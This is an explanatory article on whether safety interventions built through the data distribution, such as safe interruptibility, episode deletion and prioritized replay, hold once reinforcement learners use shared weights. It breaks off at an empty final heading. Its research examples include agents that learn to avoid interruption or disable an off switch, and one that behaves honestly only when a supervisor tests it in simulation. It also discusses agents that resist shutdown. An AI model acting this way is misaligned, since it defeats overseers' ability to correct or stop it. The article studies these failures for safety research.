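# Do safety properties engineered through the data distribution survive function approximation?

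## What does it mean to build safety into the data, and why might a neural network undo it?

A data-based safety intervention is an attempt to make a learning system safe by changing what it learns from, or how often, without changing its objective. Several of the formal guarantees for such interventions come from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called an agent, tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that earn more. Those guarantees cover agents that store a separate number for every situation they can meet. Practical systems almost always use neural networks instead, in which the same adjustable numbers serve every situation, so correcting the output for one situation also changes it for others. Whether the guarantees still hold for neural networks is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one.

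### Values and the Q-learning update

At each time step the agent is in some state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a next state. A policy is its rule for acting: for each state it gives an action, or a probability for each action. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

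The discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts 0.81 times as much as an equal reward that arrives two steps earlier.

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows a given policy. The action value, $Q(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy. An action's value can differ from its immediate reward. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that can stay inside and sort boxes, for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry a box in, for a reward of 1. Stepping through the door earns nothing, but it may have a high action value because it leads to the box outside.

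An agent that knew the true action values would only have to pick the highest one in each state. Q-learning is a method for estimating them from experience. After each step it changes one estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \,\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The first two terms in the bracket form the target, and the whole bracket is the gap between the target and the current estimate. Suppose the robot's estimate for going outside is 0.5, its best estimate for any action outdoors is 1, the discount is 0.9 and the step size is 0.1. It steps outside and gets a reward of 0. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the gap is 0.4, and the estimate rises by a tenth of the gap, to 0.54. After a second such trip, the estimate is 0.576.

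The 1 in that calculation was also an estimate. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping, and methods that learn values by bootstrapping from the next state are called temporal-difference (TD) learning. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that actually followed. Bootstrapping lets the agent learn at every step, but any error in the outdoor estimate passes into the indoor one.

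Because of the maximum in the formula, Q-learning computes its target as though the agent will next take the action it rates highest, even if the agent does something else. The behaviour policy, which produces the data, can therefore differ from the target policy, whose value the agent is learning. When they differ, the learning is off-policy. Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, instead computes its target from the action the agent actually takes next, so it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour, including its exploratory mistakes.

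A textbook exercise shows the difference. An agent has to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, a fall gives −100, and the agent moves at random about one time in ten. Q-learning learns the values of the short path along the edge, which is best for an agent that never moves at random, and its agent keeps falling off during training. Sarsa learns a longer path further from the edge.

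Off-policy learning can only work if the data include the states and actions that matter for the target policy, a requirement called coverage. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard result that Q-learning with action values stored in a table converges to the optimal values, given sufficient exploration and suitable step sizes. The behaviour policy can be unusual, as long as it keeps trying every action in every state.

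### Four interventions

An operator can interrupt an agent by temporarily overriding its actions whenever it heads toward danger. A developer can delete episodes from the record before the agent learns from them, or replay dangerous moments more often than they occurred so that rare accidents have more influence on training. The builder of a language model can filter its text corpus before training, for example by removing instructions for making weapons.

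Each of these methods changes the sampling distribution, meaning how often each state and action (or, for a language model, each kind of passage) appears in the updates that train the model. Much of their appeal is that they don't change the reward or any other objective, so a developer can apply them without having to write down what safe behaviour is.

Human interventions can also have side effects. In the warehouse example, it rains half the time, and when it rains a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, for a reward of 0. If a trip counts as a single choice, its average reward drops from 1 to 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. A robot that treats the human as part of its environment will therefore learn to stay inside. Orseau and Armstrong assume the reward function is correct and ask how to stop the interventions from distorting what the agent learns. Their goal is safe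 interruptibility, which means that after any number of interruptions, the agent should learn to act as if there would never be another. They first treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy, which leaves the task unchanged. The interrupted robot is then an off-policy learner whose behaviour policy includes the human's interference.

When several agents learn together, interrupting one can change what the others learn. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes the wheel to brake, but never when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Both cars get more reward for arriving sooner, so Bob's car learns to tailgate, which keeps Adam from braking. For agents that cannot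 observe one another's actions, the paper proposes a signal that marks every step at which a human interrupted any agent, and the learners discard those steps.

Deleting data can bias what an agent learns even when it stores values in a table instead of using a neural network. Suppose four trips outside in five bring in a box worth 1 and the fifth ends in a fall worth −4, so the average is 0. If a developer deletes the falls, every remaining trip earns 1, and the agent will learn that going outside is worth 1. This deletion changes the apparent results of going outside, whereas deleting trips regardless of how they ended would change only how often the action appears. Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the chance of an interruption depends on the state and the agents'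 actions, not on how the step turns out. This source of error should be ruled out before a failure is attributed to a neural network.

### Two states and one weight

A table needs an entry for every combination of state and action. Backgammon has around $10^{20}$ positions, and a robot with a camera faces far more possible images, so no agent could visit every entry even if it could store them all. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula, such as a neural network, that computes values from a much smaller set of shared parameters, or weights. Because the weights are shared, experience in one state can inform the estimate for a state the agent has never seen, but correcting one estimate may also change others.

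The smallest possible case has two states and one weight. The robot stands at the door and sees either a dry yard or a wet one. A trip across the dry yard is worth 1, a trip across the wet yard is worth −1, and staying in is worth 0. Each trip ends the episode, so there is no bootstrapping. A tabular learner has one entry for going out in each state, and both start at 0. With a step size of 0.1, one dry trip moves the dry entry to 0.1 and leaves the wet entry at 0. If both kinds of trip keep occurring and the step size shrinks suitably, the entries settle at 1 and −1, whether nine trips in ten are dry or only one in ten.

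Now let a single weight $w$ serve as the estimate for both yards. One dry trip moves $w$ to 0.1, which raises the estimate for the wet yard as well, although the robot has learned nothing about wet yards. If a fraction $p$ of the updates come from dry trips, $w$ stops drifting when the upward and downward pushes cancel:

$$p(1 - w) + (1 - p)(-1 - w) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 2p - 1$$

When nine in ten trips are dry, $w$ settles at 0.8 and the robot goes out even when it is wet. To prevent this, a developer might replay the wet trips until they make up 80% of the updates. The rewards stay the same, but $w$ now settles at −0.6 and the robot stays indoors even on dry days.

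The example exaggerates the effect. A real network has many weights and would easily tell a wet yard from a dry one, so it is unclear how much of the effect remains at realistic sizes. El Mhamdi and colleagues, whose agents use lookup tables, note that interruptions can cause some state-action pairs to receive more updates than others. They suggest that a neural network in place of the table may overfit the states into which interruptions push the agents. They propose more frequent replay of observations made after a long period without interruptions, which they call "likely to solve this issue", but they don't test it. This fix also changes the sampling distribution again, and it would have to work through the same shared weights. Bista lists the assumption that tabular convergence transfers to neural networks among the practical pitfalls.

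### How sharing can break the property

A safety property that holds for a tabular learner can fail for a neural network, which shares parameters across inputs. Sharing can change the solution that the network learns, make learning diverge, or cause the network to extrapolate wrongly where there are no data.

The fixed point is the set of value estimates at which the expected update is zero. In the yard example, the table's fixed point was 1 and −1 under any mix that included both kinds of trip. For the shared weight it was $2p - 1$, so changing the mix changed the fixed point. After such a change, the estimates still converge and the training curves may look healthy, but the agent ends up with different estimates of which actions are worth taking.

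Divergence means that the estimates never settle and can grow without limit. This could not happen in the yard because the targets there were fixed numbers. Under bootstrapping, the target contains another estimate. If both estimates depend on the same weight, raising the first can raise the target by more, which widens the gap between them. When the data come from the target policy itself, the agent visits the next state and usually corrects the inflated estimate there. Off-policy data may not include those visits. The combination of function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, which can cause divergence, is called the deadly triad.

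Extrapolation becomes a problem when an intervention removes something from the data entirely. Suppose the developer deletes every wet trip. The table's wet entry stays at its starting value of 0, which is uninformative but was at least chosen by the developer. The shared weight goes to 1, so the wet yard gets the same estimated value as the dry one. Q-learning can make this worse because its target uses the highest estimate among the available actions, and an action that never appears in the data may have a high estimate only because of the network's shape. Similarly, a language model will still produce some answer about a subject that its developers filtered out of the corpus, and that answer depends on what the remaining text happens to imply.

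These failures are separate and need separate evidence. If estimates stay bounded throughout a training run, the run did not diverge, but it may have settled on the wrong solution. A network large enough to fit every recorded trip exactly could make the proportion of wet trips irrelevant, but it would still have no data on the trips that a developer deleted. The remedies also differ. Importance weighting multiplies each update by a ratio of probabilities so that data from one distribution can stand in for data from another. This may correct a lopsided mix, but it cannot replace missing examples. The risks also depend on the system. A language model that learns to predict the next word of a fixed corpus does not bootstrap, so the deadly triad gives no reason to expect it to diverge, but its solution could still shift and it could still extrapolate badly.

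## Why is a tabular learner unaffected by skewed sampling?

In the yard example, the table settled at 1 and −1 under any mix of dry and wet trips. Q-learning with a table behaves the same way, even though its targets contain other estimates. As long as every action in every state keeps receiving updates, how often each is updated affects how long learning takes but not the values it reaches.

### Why the frequencies cancel

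Let $d(s,a)$ be the fraction of updates that go to action $a$ in state $s$. The average change in that entry of the table, per step, is

$$\alpha\, d(s,a)\left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \right]$$

where $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$. At the fixed point, this change is zero for every entry. Only updates to $(s,a)$ can move the entry for $(s,a)$, so each entry has its own equation, and $d(s,a)$ multiplies the whole of it. If $d(s,a)$ is above zero, it divides out, and the equation that remains contains no frequencies. The shared weight in the yard had to satisfy a single equation for both yards, so the proportion $p$ stayed in the answer.

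The remaining equations, called the Bellman optimality equations, have exactly one solution. If the entries of two tables differ by at most $\Delta$, replacing every entry with its target gives tables that differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$, because the rewards are the same and the best next-state values differ by at most $\Delta$. This replacement leaves a solution unchanged, so two different solutions would have to stay equally far apart, which is impossible when $\gamma$ is below 1.

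The estimates also have to reach this solution despite random rewards and transitions, so the theorems restrict the step sizes. For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity, so that the estimate can move any distance from its starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the noise in the estimate shrinks to zero. A step size of $1/n$ at the entry's $n$th update meets both conditions.

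Bootstrapping does let a rarely updated entry delay the others. If the warehouse robot rarely carries a box in from outside, its estimates for doing so and for walking through the door both stay wrong for a long time. But the outdoor entry eventually reaches its correct value, and the indoor entry then follows. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) verified that tabular Q-learning converges under a fixed behaviour policy, using Lean, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The same work covers a TD learner with shared weights, which also converges, but the formula for its limit contains the frequency of each state.

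### The cost in time

"Eventually" can be a long time. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a bound on the number of steps after which every entry is, with high probability, within $\varepsilon$ of its correct value. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2} + \frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

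Here $\mu_{\min}$ is the long-run frequency of the rarest state-action pair, and $t_{\text{mix}}$ measures how long the agent's path takes to become nearly independent of where it started. If a change in the data makes the rarest pair a hundred times rarer, the bound grows a hundredfold. *Hitting-Time Bounds for Asynchronous Q-Learning* (Peng, 2026) tightened the second term and proved a lower bound that matches up to logarithmic factors for certain classes of problems when the sample is large. So, at least in those cases, the dependence on the rarest pair is a property of standard Q-learning, and better analysis won't remove it.

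This matters for safety because the rarest pairs may be the dangerous ones. A developer who stops training after a fixed number of steps may have a table that is accurate for ordinary situations and badly wrong for accidents. Oversampling the accidents would help, and in a table it would not change the values that the agent's estimates converge to.

If the behaviour policy never tries some action, $\mu_{\min}$ is zero and the bound is infinite. *The Efficacy of Pessimism in Asynchronous Q-Learning* (2022) notes that this is common in practice, for example when whoever collects the data has already ruled out actions that clearly perform badly. An operator who always stops the agent before it can take a certain action also makes $\mu_{\min}$ zero.

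### Interruption as an override

Orseau and Armstrong had to deal with this gap when they applied the convergence result to interruptions. In their formal model, a function $I(s)$ marks the states in which an interruption applies, for example because a detector finds the robot at the edge of a cliff. An interruption policy $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ supplies the actions that the agent must then take, such as backing away. If the agent's own policy is $\pi$, the actions it really takes follow the mixture

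$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid s) = \theta_t I(s)\, \pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid s) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(s)\big)\, \pi(a \mid s)$$

The number $\theta_t$ is the probability that the agent obeys a button press at time $t$. It is part of the agent's design and does not depend on how often people press the button.

The definition of safe interruptibility compares two policies from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches. Let $h_t$ be the history up to time $t$, produced by the agent with its interruptions. From that point on, suppose that nobody ever interrupts again. The agent's own policy $\pi$ then has some value $V^{\pi}(h_t)$, and the best possible policy has the value $V^{*}(h_t)$. The policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of $I$ and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$, there is a sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 for which

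$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ V^{*}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t) \right] = 0$$

with probability 1. (A weaker version requires only that the average gap over time goes to zero.)

The obedience probability has to rise to 1 so that the button works every time in the limit. It has to rise slowly because an agent that obeyed perfectly from the start might never find out what the forbidden actions lead to. One schedule in the paper makes the agent explore at random with probability $c/\sqrt{n}$ on its $n$th visit to a state and ignore an interruption there with probability $c'/\sqrt{n}$, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants between 0 and 1. With $m$ actions available, each one then has a chance of at least

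$$\frac{1}{m} \cdot \frac{c}{\sqrt{n}} \cdot \frac{c'}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{cc'}{mn}$$

The sum of $1/n$ over all visits is infinite, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. If the probability of exploring and the probability of not being interrupted each fell like $1/n$, their product would fall like $1/n^2$, which has a finite sum. An action that the agent could reach only by exploring without interruption would then occur only finitely many times.

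So the guarantee requires an agent that sometimes ignores the stop button while it is learning. Under a second schedule, the probability of ignoring it is $c'/\log t$. With $c' = 1$, that is still about 7% after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues, who adapted these schedules to several agents, point out that the schedules allow for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, and that obedience could rise faster in practice. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether it can rise faster without losing the guarantee.

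Besides sufficient exploration, the proof for Q-learning assumes a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, along with bounded rewards and suitable step sizes. An interruption changes which action the agent takes, but the agent still records the action it actually took and what followed. The target uses the highest-rated next action even if an interruption is about to prevent it. Interruptions therefore affect only the frequencies $d(s,a)$, so the table still converges to the optimal values. A policy that explores less and less comes to choose the best action in each state.

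This argument isn't quite enough when several agents learn at once. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that a group's learning could settle on more than one set of values. Interruptions don't create new sets in their framework, but by making some updates more frequent, they may make the group more likely to settle on one set than another.

### Why Sarsa fails, and how to repair it

When an interruption determines the agent's next action, that action's value enters Sarsa's target, so the values Sarsa learns include the effect of interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong show this in an example with two states and a discount of 0.5.

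In the first state, action $b$ earns 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. Action $a$ earns 1 and leads to the second state. There, $a$ earns another 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take $b$, which earns 0. Without interruptions, an agent that always takes $a$ earns 1 at every step, and its value is

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$$

Staying in the first state and always taking $b$ is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so $a$ is the better choice.

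Suppose that interruptions succeed in the second state at least half the time. The first step still earns 1. The second earns at most 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25. Even if nobody interrupted the agent after that, the remaining steps would add only 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 0.5. Always taking $a$ is therefore worth at most 1.75, which is less than 1.8, so Sarsa learns to choose $b$ and stay in the first state, where it can't be interrupted. Without interruptions, this policy is worth 0.2 less than the best one, so it fails the definition.

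Q-learning keeps its estimate of 2 for action $a$, so its agent continues to walk into the second state and be interrupted. While the interruptions last, it receives less reward than Sarsa's agent would. A safely interruptible agent loses reward in this way whenever it could get more by avoiding interruptions.

Safe Sarsa repairs Sarsa by changing one term. It computes the target with a next action drawn from the agent's own policy $\pi$, even if an interruption made the agent do something else. The interruption policy then no longer appears in the equations for the fixed point, and the learner converges to the same values as Q-learning.

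### Deleting interrupted episodes

Deleting every interrupted episode to stop an agent from learning about interruptions can reverse the agent's preference. Armstrong's post *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows that this can happen even when the agent uses a table and has unlimited data.

The agent starts in a state $s_0$ with two actions, $a$ and $b$. Action $a$ leads to a state $s_1$, from which the agent moves at random to either $s_3$ or $s_4$, and it is worth $\gamma/3$. For example, $s_3$ and $s_4$ could be equally likely, with a reward of 2/3 for reaching $s_4$ and 0 for reaching $s_3$. The average reward after $s_1$ is then 1/3, which the discount for the extra step reduces to $\gamma/3$. Action $b$ is worth $\gamma/2$, so the agent should choose $b$.

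Suppose an interruption occurs every time the agent enters $s_3$, and the developer deletes the whole episode. In the episodes that remain, $s_1$ always leads to $s_4$. The table now gives $s_1$ a value of 2/3, so action $a$ appears to be worth $2\gamma/3$, while $b$ is still worth $\gamma/2$. At a discount of 0.9, the estimate for $a$ rises from 0.3 to 0.6, while $b$ stays at 0.45. The agent switches to $a$, which leads it into $s_3$ and causes more interruptions.

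This can happen even if the developer deletes only some of the episodes that reach $s_3$. With the rewards above, deleting a fraction $q$ of them makes the average reward in the remaining data $\frac{2/3}{2-q}$, which exceeds 1/2 once $q$ is greater than two thirds. More data won't help, because the table converges to the correct values for a world in which $s_3$ is rarer than it really is.

The frequencies cancelled earlier because changing $d(s,a)$ left the probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ alone. Deletion can change those probabilities. If $k(s,a,s')$ is the chance that a transition stays in the data, the learner sees

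$$P_{\text{kept}}(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{P(s' \mid s,a)\, k(s,a,s')}{\sum_{x} P(x \mid s,a)\, k(s,a,x)}$$

If $k$ depends only on the state and the action, it cancels and the learner recovers the true probabilities. It no longer cancels once it depends on where the action led.

How much the developer deletes around each interruption therefore matters. The interruption in Armstrong's example depends only on the agent being in $s_3$, so deleting just the interrupted step would leave the move from $s_1$ to $s_3$ in the data. El Mhamdi and colleagues prune their records this way, which introduces no bias under their assumptions. Deleting the whole episode also removes the move from $s_1$, and the interruption is part of that move's outcome. Even when only single steps are deleted, the agent needs some uninterrupted visits to $s_3$ to learn that state's value.

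### The learning objective decides the response

Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy, but this difference doesn't explain their responses to interruption, as Langlois and Everitt (2021) show in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. Safe Sarsa is already a counterexample, because it learns about the agent's current policy and still ignores interruptions.

The model adds one function, $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, to the usual description of a task. It gives the probability that the agent ends up taking action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. Since the function can depend on the whole policy, it can represent supervisors who test the agent elsewhere before letting it act. It can also represent worn-out motors and errors from compressing a policy to fit on cheaper hardware. The question is whether $P_A$ appears in the equations that a learning method tries to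 solve.

The sampling distribution does not appear in the Bellman optimality equations, which Q-learning solves, so Q-learning converges to the values for the task without overrides. For Sarsa, the result depends on which next action its target uses. "Virtual" Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does, so it also ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action the agent actually took, so it accounts for overrides at later steps, but not when choosing the current action. An empirical Sarsa agent may therefore avoid states in which a supervisor would step in, but it has no incentive to disguise its policy from the supervisor.

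Methods that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward respond most strongly to overrides. They evaluate a policy only by the reward it earned with the overrides in force, so avoiding an override that lowers reward counts as an improvement. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether policy-search methods could be made safely interruptible. Langlois and Everitt show that, unmodified, these methods favour policies that avoid overrides.

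There may also be no policy for empirical Sarsa to converge to. An appendix to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* gives a task with one state and a discount of 0.9. Action 1 ends the episode with a reward of 2, action 2 ends it with −2, and action 3 earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. A supervisor replaces action 3 with action 2, but only if the policy always chooses action 3. For any policy that sometimes chooses action 1 and otherwise action 3, action 3 has a value above 2, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the override applies and the value of action 3 falls to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, which is less than the 2 from action 1, so no policy always chooses the action that has the highest value under that policy.

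### Experiments with overrides

Langlois and Everitt tested Q-learning, both versions of Sarsa, and an evolution strategy, which varies a policy at random and keeps the changes that raise the total reward. All four agents stored separate numbers for each state and action rather than using a neural network.

In the first task, the agent chooses between doing a job in simulation and doing it in reality. In either place, it can do the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. In 10% of cases, the agent ends up in the place it didn't choose, so every agent experiences both.

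The other two tasks take place on small grids. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky lies on the direct path to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves, most of them away from the goal, replace 90% of the agent's actions.

| Learner | Place chosen | In simulation | In reality | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
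|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the oversight task, each method produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the real task, and the supervisor kept aborting it. Empirical Sarsa moved to the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and earned a reward of about 1. The evolution strategy needed far more training but found the highest-reward policy, which behaves honestly in simulation and exploits a flaw in the reward in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that the low-scoring Q-learning agent may be preferable, because its repeated failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

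The grid results show that indifference to overrides can also be harmful. The agents that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, because in both tasks they ignored that something else would be choosing their actions. A designer can sometimes get the right behaviour in both tasks by changing what the learner records. If the agent in the whisky task records the move it intended instead of the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. This works only if the override depends on nothing more than the agent's choice in the current state.

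The runs also show how demanding the convergence conditions are. With a $1/n$ step size, the table's values were extremely slow to reflect the reward lost to a permanent interruption, even on a tiny grid. For the off-switch task, Langlois and Everitt instead used a fixed step size of 0.1, which doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Individual runs of virtual Sarsa then fluctuated between leaving the switch alone and disabling it.

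### An agent that expects to be switched off

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced Orseau and Armstrong's paper as a new approach to corrigibility, the property of an agent that lets its makers correct it or shut it down (*New paper safely interruptible agents*, 2016). Yudkowsky objects in *Interruptibility* that the paper leaves out the hardest case. The method changes only what an agent learns after an actual interruption, but a sufficiently intelligent agent that wants some future outcome could foresee that being switched off would prevent that outcome, and could resist before it was ever interrupted. If it knew about the code that made it interruptible, it would also have no reason to keep that code.

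Orseau and Armstrong do address very capable agents. They prove the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised planner that no real computer could run and that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They offer this as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. But their planner chooses its actions as though no interruption will come, however much else it knows. An agent that accounted for future interruptions would maximise reward with the overrides in force, and the two-state example shows the result. Yudkowsky's objection therefore stands for agents that model their own shutdown. The theorems show only that a very competent agent can be indifferent to interruption.

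The guarantees for Q-learning and Sarsa have a more immediate limit: the convergence proofs all assume a table, where updating one entry leaves every other entry unchanged. $P_A$ is absent from the Bellman optimality equations however the agent stores its values, but without a table, the proofs no longer guarantee that the agent will reach a solution to those equations.

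## How does the sampling mix change what is learned once states share parameters?

In a table, making one entry more accurate doesn't make any other entry less accurate. A learner with fewer weights than states usually can't get every state right, and the sampling distribution determines where the errors fall.

Take a fixed policy, and let $v(s)$ be the true value of state $s$ and $\hat{v}(s,w)$ the estimate that the weights $w$ produce. If each update reduces the squared error in the state it samples, then over many updates the learner minimises

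$$\sum_s d(s)\left[\, v(s) - \hat{v}(s,w) \right]^2$$

where $d(s)$ is the fraction of updates that come from $s$. A table can bring every sampled term to zero. With shared weights, some terms stay above zero, and the minimum favours accuracy in the states with the largest $d(s)$. (The $2p - 1$ of the yard example is the minimum of such a sum.) Kang, in lecture slides on approximate prediction, concludes that a designer has to specify how much the error in each state matters. Anyone who interrupts an agent or oversamples its accidents changes that specification, often without meaning to.

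### An interrupted agent with one shared weight

An invented example shows how this affects safe interruptibility. Each episode starts in state A or state B. The agent chooses "go" or "stay", receives its reward, and the episode ends. Going is worth 1 in A and 0 in B, and staying is worth 0.6 in both. The agent has one weight for "go" and one for "stay", and both states share them.

A fixed behaviour policy collects the data, and 75% of the "go" samples come from A. The weight for "go" settles at the average of what the samples earned:

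$$w = 0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0 = 0.75$$

This is more than 0.6, so the agent goes. Now an overseer starts to block 80% of the attempts to go in A, and makes the agent stay instead. Out of every 100 attempts, 15 of the 75 in A survive, along with all 25 in B. The mix is now 0.15 to 0.25, and

$$w = \frac{0.15}{0.15 + 0.25} = 0.375$$

The agent now stays. The blocked attempts are recorded as stays worth 0.6, so they don't affect the other weight. No reward has changed, and the data contain no penalty for being interrupted. Every episode ends after one action, so there is no bootstrapping, and nothing diverges. The agent's choice still depends on how often the overseer stepped in, and it flips once the overseer blocks more than half of the attempts in A.

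A table's entries for "go" would be 1 in A and 0 in B under either mix, so its agent would go in A and stay in B with or without the overseer. Even before the interruptions, the agent with the shared weight made an error in B, where it went instead of staying. Sharing the weight therefore causes a problem without any interruptions, and the loss of indifference to interruption is an additional one.

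Overseers more often block bad actions, which shifts the weight the other way. If A and B supply equal numbers of attempts, the weight on A is 0.5 and the agent stays. If the overseer then blocks 80% of the attempts in B, where going is worth nothing, 50 attempts remain in A for every 10 in B, and the weight on A rises to 0.83. The agent now prefers to go in both states, even though the overseer blocks most of its attempts in B.

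Importance weighting can undo the shift. In the first version, one attempt in five survives in A, so counting each survivor five times restores the original mix of 0.75 to 0.25 and a weight of 0.75. Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, use the same correction for an agent that replays surprising experiences more often than others. They note that uneven replay changes the solution the estimates converge to, and they multiply the update from experience $i$ by

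$$\left( \frac{1}{N} \cdot \frac{1}{P(i)} \right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of stored experiences and $P(i)$ is the probability of replaying this one. At $\beta = 1$ the correction is complete. Their agents started with $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and reached 1 only at the end of training, on the hypothesis that a small bias does little harm while everything else is still changing. In the go-or-stay example, a $\beta$ of 0.5 would multiply the surviving samples by about 2.2 instead of 5. The weight would be 0.57, and the agent would still stay.

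A replay system sets $P(i)$ itself, so the value is available for the correction. A developer correcting for interruptions has to know how often the overseer blocks each action in each state, and some attempts have to go through. Orseau and Armstrong's guarantee makes this harder, because it requires the probability of obeying the button to rise to 1. If the overseer presses the button at every attempt in A, and the agent ignores it with probability $1/\log t$, each attempt that goes through needs a weight of about 14 after a million steps, and the weight keeps growing. Without the correction, the share of "go" samples from A falls towards zero, and so does $w$, whereas a table only needs attempts to keep going through indefinitely.

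Even a table is vulnerable if the data misrepresent an action's results, as in Armstrong's deleted episodes. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof (2026), in *Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay*, point out that prioritized replay can cause the same problem without deleting anything. When an action has several possible results, the surprising ones are replayed more often, which distorts the average target. One of their fixes uses the priorities to choose a state and action, then draws uniformly from the results recorded for that pair. With a neural network, the fix had to rely on approximate groups of similar experiences, but it still reduced the damage from rare extreme rewards in four of five simplified Atari games.

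Sampling from the optimal policy doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose the best action either. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) gives an example with two states and one weight. The data come from the optimal policy, which spends a third of its time in state 1 and two thirds in state 2. Choosing the best action requires rating state 2 above state 1, which any negative weight would do. A learner trained on complete returns, without bootstrapping, still settles on a weight that leads to the worse action. The weighted error measures how far the estimates are from the true values, and the estimates with the smallest error can still rank the states in the wrong order.

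### The projected Bellman equation

With bootstrapping, the targets change as the weights change, and changing the behaviour policy raises two problems. The lecture slides *Off-policy methods with approximation* distinguish a problem with the future (which next actions the targets assume) from a problem with the present (which states get updated). Safe Sarsa solves the first, which is enough when values are stored in a table, but the second remains when states share weights.

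Suppose that the estimates are linear, meaning that each is a weighted sum of numbers describing the state, called features. If TD learning of a fixed policy's values converges, the result satisfies the projected Bellman equation:

$$\Phi w = \Pi_D \left( R + \gamma P \Phi w \right)$$

- $\Phi$ is a matrix with one row of features per state, and $w$ is the list of weights, so $\Phi w$ is the list of estimated values.
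- $R$ is the list of expected rewards, $\gamma$ is the discount, and $P$ gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state under the target policy. The bracket is therefore the list of targets.
- $D$ is the sampling distribution, written as a matrix with the frequency of each state on its diagonal.
- $\Pi_D = \Phi(\Phi^\top D \Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top D$ is the projection. It replaces the list of targets with the closest list that some choice of weights can produce, where "closest" means the smallest squared error weighted by $D$.

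The sampling distribution appears only in the projection. A table can represent any list of values, so its projection changes nothing and $D$ drops out of the equation, provided every state has a positive frequency. If the features can represent the true values $V$ exactly, then $V$ solves the equation under every sampling distribution. Since $V = R + \gamma P V$, the weights that represent $V$ give targets equal to $V$, which the projection leaves unchanged.

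In *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) prove that a condition they call rank invariance is necessary and sufficient for there to be no other solution in this case. They expect the condition to hold in most problems. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the approximation error also disappears beyond the linear case once the available functions include the true values, which is why the size of a network matters.

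When the features fall short, changing the algorithm may not help. Rearranged, the equation is $Aw = b$, with

$$A = \Phi^\top D\,(\Phi - \gamma P \Phi), \qquad b = \Phi^\top D R$$

TD updates the weights once before its targets change. Fitted Q-iteration fits the weights completely to one set of targets before computing the next, and deep Q-learning falls between the two because it computes targets from a copy of the network that it holds fixed for a while. Wu and colleagues show that in the linear case all three methods solve this same system. They can differ in whether they converge, but the system they solve always includes $D$. Q-learning's maximum makes the equation nonlinear, but the projection enters it in the same way.

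### One chain, two answers

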